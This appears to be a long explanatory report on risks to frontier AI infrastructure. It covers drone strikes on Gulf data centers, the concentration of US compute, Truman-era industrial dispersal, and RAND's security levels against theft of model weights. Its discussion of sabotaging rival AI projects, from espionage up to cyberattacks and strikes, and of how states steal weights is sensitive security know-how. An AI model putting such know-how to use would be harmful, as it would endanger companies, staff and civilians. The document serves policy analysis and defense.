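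Iran also had reasons for the strikes that were unrelated to what was on the servers. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense research institute RUSI, lists hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air defenses and imposing economic costs. Striking a well-known American company's building serves all of these purposes even if the building handles only civilian work, such as restaurant orders. Keeping military work out of a data center may therefore protect it less in practice than it does in law.

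### How hard they are to defend

*Clouds of war* (2026), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls the March attack the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers. Within days, on March 5, the opposing American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers, according to reports cited by Lawfare, a legal and national security publication.

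Data centers' fences, guards and cameras are meant to stop people on the ground. The sites need a lot of cooling and electrical equipment, much of it outdoors, and damage to that equipment can take a site offline even if the computers aren't hit. Large data centers are also nearly impossible to hide. Their cooling equipment alone makes them visible from space, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

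Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that data centers in the Middle East might need missile defenses. These would help, but an air-defense missile can cost many times as much as the drone it shoots down, and an attacker can send more drones. Sites in Tennessee or Texas are much safer because drones launched from Iran can't reach them. But an attacker can smuggle drones close to a distant target, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it damaged bombers deep inside Russia with small drones brought in by truck.

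### Where the largest AI data centers are

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of large AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company documents. The table lists the five largest in its data, ranked by power in late November 2026. The users listed are from June data on Epoch AI's page about record-setting sites. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022.

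| Site | Location | Main users | Power for computing | H100 equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

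For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. The power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about four times out of five, so Colossus 2 could plausibly be anywhere from 890 to 1,740 MW. The ranking changes quickly. New Carlisle was still first in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6.

None of the sites in Epoch AI's June data is in California. The data mostly leaves out older and smaller data centers, which are plentiful in Santa Clara, but the computers that train frontier models are overwhelmingly in other states. A company can therefore face earthquake risk at its San Francisco offices and tornado risk at its Memphis data center.

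Separating the researchers' offices from the computers prevents one disaster from destroying both, but if a company needs both, a disaster at either site can stop it from training a model. The separation makes the company safer only if it has substitutes for each.

### How computing is concentrated

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing, and the five in the table have 28 percent of that power. The list covers only part of the world's AI computing. An earlier version, with 86 sites, covered an estimated 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The computing left out is largely at sites too small to train the biggest models quickly.

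Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, more than any other state. The Abilene campus is the largest now, and an expansion there for Microsoft is due to add about 1.5 million H100 equivalents by late 2027. Google is building a campus at Goodnight, in the Texas Panhandle, that should reach about 2 million in October 2027, more than any site in the world has today. OpenAI has two other Texas sites under construction, and Meta has one in Temple. These projections date from June, and construction could run late.

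Rival companies' data centers are also sometimes close together, much as the companies are in San Francisco. In New Albany, Ohio, Meta's site is across the street from one of Google's, according to *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter datacenterrichness. Rivals can also share a site. Anthropic rents computing at both of SpaceX's Colossus sites, so a fire at Colossus 2 could set back two competing frontier AI companies. This is the same correlated risk as in the corridor, but it affects different groups of companies.

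The sites also share power grids. The mainland United States has three large grids that exchange little electricity, and one of them covers most of Texas. In February 2021 a winter storm forced the Texas operator to cut off more than four million homes and businesses, and the grid came within minutes of a collapse that could have lasted weeks. Epoch AI counts sites by state rather than by grid, so its figures don't give the exact number of sites on each grid. But a single grid operator, PJM, covers most of Ohio and Virginia, which have seven sites each, as well as New Carlisle.

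Some sites avoid this by making their own electricity. The Colossus sites run mainly on their own gas turbines and batteries, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Such a site can keep running through a grid failure but depends on its gas supply, and in the Texas storm the gas system froze too.

### Why training can be far from the staff

A researcher in San Francisco trains a model by sending instructions to a data center and reading the results. A signal takes about 0.03 seconds to travel to Memphis and back through fiber-optic cable, which hardly matters for a job that lasts weeks. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centers, points out that training also has no users waiting for responses, so companies can do it wherever land and power are cheap.

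The chips used to train a model are harder to place far apart. At each step of training, thousands of them compute separate adjustments to the model's weights, then combine the results before starting the next step, so any delay in communication between them recurs at every step. This is the main technical reason for building one very large site instead of many smaller ones.

Companies are getting better at spreading one training run over several campuses, and Google has groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus that suit this. A run spread over three campuses still stops when any one of them fails, unless the software can continue on the other two. Planners should find out whether it can before counting a spread-out run as safer.

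Answering users is different because someone is waiting. A round trip between Dubai and a data center in Virginia takes at least a tenth of a second. That delay is noticeable in a spoken conversation, and it has a larger effect on a program that has to make hundreds of requests in a row. Serving people from nearby also cuts the cost of moving data. But a tenth of a second is trivial for an ordinary written answer that takes ten seconds to produce. Companies could serve much of the Gulf's chatbot traffic from Europe with little loss of speed, so the better commercial reasons to build in the Gulf are cheap energy and willing investors.

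### Building frontier data centers abroad

In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The best-known project is OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, owned by the Emirati company G42. Epoch AI projected in June that the campus would reach about 2 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028. In April 2026 the Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy the campus if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

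Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) sets out four risks of such projects. It is a scoping paper, the first in a nine-month series, and does not yet estimate how likely each risk is. Google, which builds data centers around the world, helps fund the series through its charitable arm.

The first risk is that someone steals a data center's chips or model weights, sabotages its equipment, or gains hidden access. Brookings is most concerned about sites where companies develop new models. But sites that only run models for users also hold copies of the weights, so a company that refuses to train in a foreign country but serves its best model from there still exposes that model's weights to theft.

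Foreign law creates another risk, since a host government, whether an ally or a rival, may be able to order a company to hand over data or change how it operates.

The third risk is dependency. If American companies came to need data centers in a particular country, its government would gain influence over them and over the United States, and that influence would be hard to undo. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it doubts that data centers will become as concentrated.

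The last risk is physical attack. Even a host government that promises not to seize a data center can't guarantee that its neighbors won't bomb it. Brookings says stronger buildings, underground sites, drone jamming and air defenses could help protect data centers, but warns that these measures are costly and might not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones.

Of these, theft probably deserves the most attention, because a company can replace a destroyed building but cannot get back a stolen copy of its weights.

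Keeping all computing in the United States has drawbacks too. New sites there can wait years for a grid connection, and some counties have temporarily banned new data centers. Brookings therefore asks which kinds of work could go to which countries, and under what conditions. A company might, for example, serve an older model from Abu Dhabi and keep its newest one at home. If thieves copied the older model's weights, they would get a model that competitors could already match.

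### Deterrence by sabotage

Iran attacked data centers to hurt its enemies in a war that had already begun. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider a different reason, which is to stop a rival from building an AI that is too powerful. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their argument goes like this:

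- A country that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, could dominate every other country.
- If it lost control of that AI instead, everyone would be in danger.
- Other countries would therefore want to stop the project whether they expected it to go well or badly.
- They could do so, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.
- Each government knows this, so none would dare to make an open attempt.

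*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this kind of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. The threats escalate from spying to hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers or their power plants, and finally a wider conflict. According to the paper, the physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

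The lower steps of this ladder would affect the Bay Area first, even though the data centers are elsewhere. A government that wants to know how far a project has progressed would start with its staff, their devices and their messages. Foreign governments could therefore put pressure on the corridor's people and offices for years without a missile strike.

To keep a crisis from escalating, Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to make clear in advance what they would do at each step, and to allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary chatbot services. They also advise building large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack on one would not kill city residents.

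Companies have followed this advice only where it suited them. Abilene and New Carlisle are far from any big city, but Colossus 2 is in Memphis, which has about 600,000 people. Moving data centers away from cities could make an attack more likely, because an attacker who no longer expects to kill thousands of civilians has one less reason to hold back. But that is a poor argument for building them in cities, because using a city as a shield would violate governments' duty to keep civilians out of danger.

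### Objections to the theory

The theory assumes that rivals can tell when a project has become dangerous. A data center that trains new models looks much like one that runs existing models, and often the same one does both. AI may also improve in many small steps, with no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that inspectors could solve this problem, perhaps using AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. But the United States and China would have to trust each other enough to allow inspections, and with that much trust they would have less need to threaten sabotage.

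*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies became very good at resisting hackers and insiders, a rival that wanted to stop them would have only missiles left, and that a standoff that depends on missile strikes is dangerously unstable. The theory therefore conflicts with ordinary security advice, because a company that protected its weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services would also block much of the quiet sabotage that is supposed to keep the peace.

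Hendrycks and colleagues reply that full protection is unachievable. Burying a large data center could make construction take three to five times as long and raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They also want governments to agree not to fortify data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. Such an agreement looks harder to reach after the Gulf strikes. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and the strikes give it a clear reason to build them that is unrelated to superintelligence.

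Critics also worry that talking about attacks on data centers makes them more likely. The paper presents sabotage as something governments would do anyway, which is a fair defense of the prediction. But it also recommends that governments improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks on rival projects, and a reader can accept the prediction and still reject that advice.

The March strikes showed that a government will attack data centers and can disable them for months, but they are weaker evidence about this theory than they might seem. Iran was already at war, and it hit buildings in smaller neighboring countries. A Chinese missile strike on Tennessee would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, and a threat to launch one is much harder to believe.

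The two sides are also unequal. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Losing a site that size would barely affect the United States. Because China is behind, it has more reason to sabotage, while the United States has less reason to fear losing any single site, so the threat may not be very mutual.

### Would destroying a data center stop a project?

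A company that loses a data center still has its researchers, and its weights if it kept a copy elsewhere. Training software regularly saves the weights so that work can resume after a fault, as it did in Meta's Llama 3 run. If the company also sends those copies to another state, it can resume training there after an attack.

Suppose a training run would take 90 days on all of Colossus 2, and someone destroys the site on day 45. Abilene has about 70 percent as much computing power, so the remaining half would take about 65 days there instead of 45, and the model would be finished about three weeks late. In practice the delay would be longer, because Abilene is busy with OpenAI's work and OpenAI would want a great deal of money to make room for a competitor. At some sites, engineers would also have to adapt the software to different chips. A delay of several months seems more realistic.

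Similarly, Gulf customers with copies of their data elsewhere mostly resumed operations, while data stored only in the destroyed zone was lost. Their work was much easier to move than a frontier training run, because services such as a bank's website need far fewer chips.

Attacking a facility can backfire if its experts survive. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that the attack pushed Iraq into a larger and more secret nuclear weapons program, although other scholars think it usefully delayed Iraq's efforts. After an attack, an AI company might likewise get more money and protection from its government.

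Supporters of the deterrence theory can answer that a delay is enough. If the leading projects are only months apart, a delay of several months could erase a company's or country's lead, and a new AI data center takes up to about two years to build. An attacker can also strike again, and recovery is hard in a place that stays within range, as in AWS's Bahrain region.

Destroying one site would therefore hurt a project badly without ending it. An attacker would have to keep hitting several sites in different states to end the project, and that would amount to a war. The company can reduce the damage from a single strike by keeping recent copies of its weights at a site on another power grid, making sure its software runs on more than one kind of chip, and arranging in advance to use someone else's computers. The last measure only works if its competitors haven't all made the same arrangement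 with the same supplier.

Staff would matter more after an attack on a data center, because they would have to restore service. UNIDIR notes that civilians can lose their legal protection from attack if they take a direct part in fighting, and asks how this rule applies to the staff of a data center that serves an army. The law is also unsettled for an engineer in San Francisco who restores that service from a laptop at home.

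## The American attempt to disperse industry in the 1950s

The United States government was worried about air attacks on concentrated industry 75 years before drones hit Amazon's data centers. In August 1951 President Harry Truman ordered federal agencies to favor new factories well away from crowded industrial areas. His policy is the closest American precedent for spreading out the AI industry, and some historians think it helped create Silicon Valley.

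### Lessons from bombing Germany and Japan

The idea of dispersing industry came largely from Americans who had studied the effects of American bombing. The historian of science Peter Galison, in *War against the Center* (2001), traces it to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, which employed more than a thousand people to assess what air raids had done to Germany and Japan.

Scattered factories had been hard to destroy. After heavy raids in 1943, Germany split its production of aircraft bodies among hundreds of sites, many in forest clearings, and output rose in 1944. About half the country's ball bearings came from one complex at Schweinfurt. American bombers damaged it badly, but by August 1944 the Germans had moved half of it elsewhere.

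Germany lost control of the air anyway, because it ran short of trained pilots and aviation fuel. The fuel needed an additive made from tetraethyl lead, which only two German plants produced, so the aircraft built in hundreds of well-hidden factories all depended on those two plants. The Allies never took advantage of this, which the survey called a major missed opportunity.

In Hiroshima the major factories were on the edge of the city and escaped serious damage, while the hospitals in the center were in ruins. The survey's staff asked what would have happened to an American city. By 1946, three years before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, they recommended partially dispersing American centers.

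### Truman's policy

In September 1948 the National Security Resources Board, which advised the president on preparing the economy for war, warned that dense groups of factories invited attack. Companies took little notice. Truman's *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion* (1951) reported that they were spending about $18 billion a year on new plants and equipment, largely in areas already full of industry. By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and the Korean War had begun.

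Truman left existing factories alone, because breaking up established industries might do more harm than the bombs it was meant to guard against. The policy covered new and expanding plants. It also promised that they could find suitable sites close to cities in every part of the country, so that no region would have to lose its industry to another. Agencies had three kinds of incentive to offer:

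- As far as practicable, only plants that met the dispersal standards would get special tax certificates, scarce building materials and emergency defense loans.
- The government would give dispersal primary consideration when it chose sites for its own plants.
- Defense contracts would make as much use as possible of dispersed sites.

The tax certificate let a company deduct the cost of a new plant from its taxable income over five years, instead of twenty or more. Suppose a $10 million factory would normally take 25 years to write off, at $400,000 a year. With a certificate for the full cost, the company could deduct $2 million a year. At the 52 percent corporate tax rate of the mid-1950s, the larger deduction lowered its tax bill by about $830,000 in each of the first five years. The company paid more tax later, when it had none of the factory's cost left to deduct, so the certificate worked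 like an interest-free loan from the Treasury.

Truman's statement gave no distances, but a National Security Resources Board booklet, *Is Your Plant a Target?*, recommended sites 10 to 20 miles from major military installations and from any densely populated or highly industrialized part of a city. New industrial areas were also supposed to stay small and well apart so that they didn't become targets themselves. Charles Wilson, who directed the mobilization effort, told industrialists that a man who had helped bomb Germany had convinced him 10 or 20 miles was reasonably safe.

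In 1952 the Commerce Department published instructions for communities to find their own safe distance:

- Mark every plant in a list of defense-related industries that has more than 100 workers on its busiest shift.
- Slide a transparent four-mile circle, which stands for the area one atomic bomb would destroy, across the map. Note wherever it takes in 16,000 of these workers.
- Do the same on a census map, looking for 200,000 residents.
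- Connect the centers of the circles on each map and combine the two outlines. The result is the target zone.
- Draw a line 10 miles outside the zone, and put new defense plants beyond it.

Companies had to attach such a map when they applied for a tax certificate. Galison emphasizes this requirement because factory owners and city officials learned from it to look at their own towns the way a bomber crew would.

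### Opposition from the older industrial regions

In July 1951, according to TIME, members of Congress from New England, the Middle Atlantic and the Great Lakes defeated a stronger version of the idea, a proposal by Albert Rains of Alabama to force new defense plants into less populated inland areas. When Truman issued his order the next month, House Republican leader Joe Martin of Massachusetts said Congress might as well go home. Senator Theodore Green of Rhode Island, a Democrat like Truman, argued that compact industrial areas were easier to defend than scattered plants. People now make the same argument for gathering AI work at one guarded site.

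Part of the quarrel was over what "dispersal" meant. Truman's officials meant moving factories to the outskirts of the same city. Many Southerners hoped it meant moving them to other states, and many New Englanders feared that it did. At a government meeting with industrialists that September, representatives of Alabama and Louisiana asked how the policy would bring them factories. Officials told the audience that it would not mean wholesale relocation to distant states.

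The dispute returned in 1956, when Senator Wallace Bennett of Utah proposed adding dispersal to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry for national defense. *Geographic Resilience Under the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2025) describes the debate. Bennett warned that bombs on five cities would destroy half the country's steel industry. Prescott Bush of Connecticut replied that dispersal would separate factories from their skilled workers and managers, and would give federal officials "dictatorial power" to favor some regions. He said the government would also have to pay higher prices for what it bought and cover the cost of housing and services in undeveloped places. Bennett answered that the government could refuse to subsidize vulnerable sites without telling anyone where to build.

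John Fogarty warned the House in *Remarks of Honorable John E. Fogarty* that the amendment could hurt Rhode Island. The state is so small, and Providence so dominates it, that an official could rule out the whole state. Woonsocket, which the government already classed as distressed, had been working to attract new industries, and Fogarty thought the amendment could undo all of that work. He expected harm even if no agency ever enforced the clause, because investors would read it as a warning to stay away.

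Congress passed Bennett's amendment, and a version of it was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026. The Code's *Declaration of policy* directs agencies to apply "the principle of geographic dispersal" when they build or help pay for industrial facilities, but only where this is practicable and consistent with a sound economy. The clause concerns places "vulnerable to attack by an enemy," so it does not cover earthquake risk.

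### What the policy achieved

By the middle of 1955, construction worth $30 billion had qualified for the tax break, according to Galison, and by 1956 the government had approved 58 communities' surveys. It's hard to say how much of that construction the policy moved, because a company that had always meant to build on cheap land outside the city could also get the tax break.

Many companies did intend to disperse. Galison acknowledges that land prices, transport, racial tension and a postwar housing shortage were already pushing people and businesses out of city centers. He claims only that the fear of bombing made the move respectable and helped fund it, and his evidence supports that.

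Dodge makes a larger claim, that the commitment to dispersal succeeded in changing where American manufacturing was located. He points to missile contractors that moved to Utah and to the long shift of industry toward the South and West. But he also says that Congress never gave the policy real tools and that low wages and weak unions drew companies south. Without those tools, the policy is unlikely to have been the main cause of such a large migration. Truman had also promised not to build up one region at another's expense, so the growth of the South and West is an odd measure of his policy's success.

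By 1960, an official order had made federal agencies responsible for dispersing new plants of national importance. But the government conceded in a document that year that "there is no active program of dispersion," as quoted by Ptak (2015), who writes about old science books.

Bigger bombs had also made the distances obsolete. The 10-mile line suited atomic bombs of the kind dropped on Japan. By 1954, after both superpowers had tested much more powerful hydrogen designs, a magazine map of threatened steel towns used circles 25 miles in radius. A company that had complied by building 15 miles out in 1952 was inside the larger circle two years later. Ben Moreell, who chaired a large steel company, estimated that dispersing a quarter of the steel industry would cost about $10 billion, and few companies would spend that kind of money to move to a distance that might not stay safe.

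### Whether dispersal helped create Silicon Valley

The historian Margaret O'Mara argues in *Cities of Knowledge* (2005) that Cold War policy favored suburban research districts. The federal government was funding a great deal of science and advanced weaponry, and its dispersal rules gave contractors a reason to do the work outside big cities. Universities with suburban land could benefit from both the funding and the rules. Stanford University, which had more than 8,000 acres near Palo Alto, opened an industrial park on part of its land in the early 1950s for companies that wanted to be near its laboratories. The park became one of the starting points of Silicon Valley.

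Palo Alto fits part of the argument well. It is about 30 miles from San Francisco. San Jose, to the south, had fewer than 100,000 people in 1950, too few to make a target zone by the Commerce Department's method. But in 1956 the aircraft company Lockheed chose a site in Sunnyvale, beside the naval air station Moffett Field, for its missile plant, which soon became the valley's largest employer. The 1951 standards called for 10 to 20 miles between new industry and major military installations. If the government had insisted on that distance, the valley might have lost its biggest defense plant.

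Stanford also had its own reasons to build the park. It needed income, and its founding grant barred it from selling its land, so it leased plots to companies. Frederick Terman, its dean of engineering, had encouraged electronics firms to settle nearby since the 1930s. Hewlett-Packard started in Palo Alto in 1939.

O'Mara's comparison of cities is the best test of how much dispersal mattered. She compared the Bay Area with Philadelphia and Atlanta, relying more on history than on statistics, according to Tropics of Meta's *Looking for the City of Knowledge* (2011). The same federal rules applied in all three places, but only the Bay Area became Silicon Valley. Philadelphia made its main attempt in the city itself, where planners cleared a neighborhood to make room. The federal rules alone therefore can't explain the difference, and O'Mara's explanation also depends on other factors, such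 as an ambitious university with land to spare and prosperous suburbs that scientists liked.

Dispersal policy probably made Palo Alto somewhat more attractive than San Francisco. It can't explain why Palo Alto did better than the suburbs of Boston, New York or Philadelphia, because companies could claim the same benefits there. Federal research money and defense orders look like the stronger cause. Separating their effect from that of dispersal policy would require records of which sites each contractor considered and why it rejected the others.

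*Project East River*, a 1952 study for the government, recommended constant vigilance against the growth of new centers. Such a center grew around Stanford. The electronics companies already there attracted others, and a suburb that had seemed safe because it was nearly empty became the middle of an industrial corridor.

### The arithmetic of dispersal

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what a company gains and loses by spreading out. Suppose a company keeps everything it needs at one site, which has a 2 percent chance of a disabling loss and a 5 percent chance of a theft each year. It then sets up full copies at other sites with the same risks, and events at each site are independent of those at the others.

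The company loses everything only if all three sites fail in the same year, and the chance of that is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0008 percent. A thief, however, needs to succeed at only one site. The chance that all three avoid theft is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7 percent, which leaves about a 14.3 percent chance of at least one theft.

| Full copies | Chance of losing all of them in a year | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
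| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | about 14.3% |

The second copy provides nearly all the protection. It lowers the chance of total loss by 1.96 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 4.75, so it is worth having if total loss would be at least 2.4 times as bad as a theft. The third copy lowers the chance of total loss by less than 0.04 points and raises the chance of theft by about 4.5, so on these numbers it is worth having only if total loss would be at least about 115 times as bad as a theft.

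The calculation is different for rival companies. Suppose three of them share a region that has a 2 percent chance each year of an event that stops them all. If each moves to its own region with an independent 2 percent risk, the chance that all three stop in the same year falls from 2 percent to 0.0008 percent, but the chance that at least one stops rises from 2 percent to about 5.9 percent. The expected number of stopped companies is 0.06 a year either way.

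Dispersal therefore replaces a rare shutdown of the whole industry with more frequent shutdowns of single companies. The public is better off if customers can switch to the companies still running, which requires spare chips and software that works with more than one company's models. But each company still has a 2 percent chance of a shutdown, so it has no reason to pay for the move.

### Shared suppliers, software and staff

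Those tiny probabilities are correct only if the sites fail independently, and in practice they seldom do. Suppose a quarter of each site's 2 percent annual risk comes from something all three share, such as a supplier. The chance of losing all three at once is then about 0.5 percent a year, more than 600 times the figure in the table. Adding more sites would hardly change it.

Suppliers are the easiest shared cause to overlook. Dodge gives a modern counterpart to Germany's two tetraethyl lead plants, the mines in one part of North Carolina that produce 80 percent of the world's high-purity quartz, which chipmakers need. A hurricane flooded the mines in 2024. An AI company could put data centers on four continents and still wait for chips that depend on that quartz.

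Identical equipment can also fail in the same way everywhere. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch from the grid to backup power at the same moment to protect their equipment, which nearly caused a regional blackout. The same month, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world at unrelated organizations, including hospitals, banks and airports.

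Shared software also changes the theft figures. If three copies sit behind the same software, an intruder who finds one flaw may be able to reach all of them. In the extreme case, where an attempt succeeds against all three copies or none, the chance of at least one theft stays at 5 percent instead of rising to 14.3 percent. This helps a company that holds all three copies, since a second stolen copy adds little harm, but it hurts three rivals that use the same software, because one flaw would expose all of them.

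Staff are probably the hardest to disperse. If a company has three sites but only one team that knows how to restart the system, the other two sites are of little use after an earthquake cuts off that team. Germany had the same problem with pilots, who were much harder to replace than aircraft.

### What carries over to AI companies

Truman's planners could keep factories near their workers and still put them out of range, because an atomic bomb destroyed an area only a few miles across. This no longer worked against hydrogen bombs, which destroyed a much larger area, and it doesn't work against earthquakes either. An AI company could follow the 1951 standards today by moving from San Francisco to Palo Alto. It would keep its staff, but it would still be in the area that the HayWired earthquake would damage, and it would be closer to the San Andreas Fault. Moving out of the damage area would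 mean giving up much of the corridor's labor market, which was Bush's objection in 1956.

The objection is stronger for AI than it was for steel. A steelmaker that built in a new town could train many of its workers there, but a frontier AI company relies on a small number of researchers who can resign and join a nearby competitor.

The threat is also different. Bombers have to destroy most of an industry to cripple it, so every extra factory makes that harder, while a spy needs only one copy of a model's weights. Dispersal still works well for data centers, as Amazon's customers in the Gulf found, but it can make weights and trade secrets less safe.

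Some planners of the period did think about protecting people and information. *Disaster Planning for Oil and Gas Industries*, a 1955 manual, has sections on alternate corporate headquarters, remote reporting centers, protection of records, emergency financial procedures and the dispersal of new installations. Most of these measures would suit OpenAI or Anthropic with few changes, and a company could adopt them without moving anyone permanently.

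In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, applied a similar idea to telephone networks. He proposed connecting many small stations, each by several routes, so that none was essential. He estimated that a network with about three times the minimum number of links could keep nearly three quarters of its stations in touch after an attack. An AI company could similarly give people in several cities the authority and access to switch off a model, so that no one office is essential.

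Truman's government also had more influence over the companies it wanted to move than today's government has over frontier AI companies. It bought weapons on a huge scale and controlled supplies of steel and other scarce materials. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from private investors and customers. A tax break on buildings means little to a company whose main expenses are chips and salaries. Since 2025, federal tax law has let companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the first year, wherever they install it, so a faster write-off no longer gives them a reason to choose one place over another.

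Bennett's principle may still be useful where public money or land is involved. An agency that lends money or leases federal land to a data center can ask for a site on a different power grid from the company's other sites. It has no such leverage over a privately funded office in San Francisco.

Truman's decision to leave existing plants alone would suit AI companies better than it suited steelmakers, because much of their growth is still to come. If CBRE's forecast for AI firms' offices in the Bay Area is even half right, these companies have not yet leased most of the space they will occupy in 2030. A government could pay part of the cost of putting some of that space in other regions, on condition that the staff there can run the company's systems without help from California.

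## Proposals to move frontier AI work to secure sites

Truman's planners spread factories out because one bomb could destroy everything close together. People who worry mainly about spies tend to want the most sensitive AI work gathered instead at a *secure site*, a guarded place with restricted access. Some proposals would move only the model weights and the computers that hold them. Others would also move the researchers, which is much harder.

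### RAND's five security levels

Security specialists usually compare AI companies' protections on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with about 30 experts. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and asked the experts which methods of theft each group could carry out. Each level on the scale is the protection needed to stop one of those groups and includes all the measures of the levels below.

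| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second check at login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept off laptops, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, sweeps for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests of employees |
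| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

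At SL5, a company has to assume that several of its defenses will fail, so RAND asks for eight independent layers. Apart from the copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, and even people allowed into the room can't carry much data out. Engineers may not plug in outside devices to make repairs, even if the repairs then take much longer. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

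RAND's experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation with top priority. If the second group is right, a government could spend billions on a guarded campus and still have the model weights stolen.

Limiting how fast data can leave, one of the disputed measures, protects model weights better than ideas. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model takes about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. But a valuable training method may fit in a few lines of code or in an engineer's memory. In a follow-up report, RAND found that such know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people, which makes it far harder to contain. Protecting it means controlling where and how researchers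 work.

### Where the companies stand

No public body rates the companies on this scale. The most specific public judgment comes from *Security*, a talk Lisa Thiergart gave on May 30, 2025. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from the AI companies. She estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that some were much further behind. This was her own impression, and it is now 18 months old.

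The newer evidence is indirect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a December review, quotes Anthropic's security policy, which covered criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. This is roughly SL3. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against states. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted to improve its security before training its next generation of models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No frontier company appears to claim publicly that it has reached SL5.

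### Who has proposed what

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that spring, made the best-known early call for secure sites. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he complained that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups". He wanted data centers cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, with researchers working in rooms built for handling secret intelligence. In another chapter he predicted that the government would take charge by 2027 or 2028 and that a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location, but neither had happened by the end of 2026.

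Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes what such a program might involve. Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists. They propose a new data center designed for security from the start. The Energy Department would supervise the project, and the AI companies would do much of the technical work, because most of the specialists doubted that the government could run such a project day to day.

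Harris and Harris expect the project to cost well over $300 billion a year, the amount the largest cloud companies were due to spend on infrastructure in 2025. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. But much of the $300 billion is for computing that companies would buy anyway, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of security. Private investors would pay for most of the computing and share the profits from any model that was safe to sell. The government would pay for security and oversight.

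Harris and Harris also claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier company. They may know more than they can publish, but much of their evidence comes from unnamed insiders, and the public cases, such as Ding's at Google, show much less.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is narrower. It told agencies to expand the use of classified computing and to write technical standards for high-security data centers that would run AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. These data centers would need copies of some companies' model weights, but the plan didn't ask the companies to move their researchers or training.

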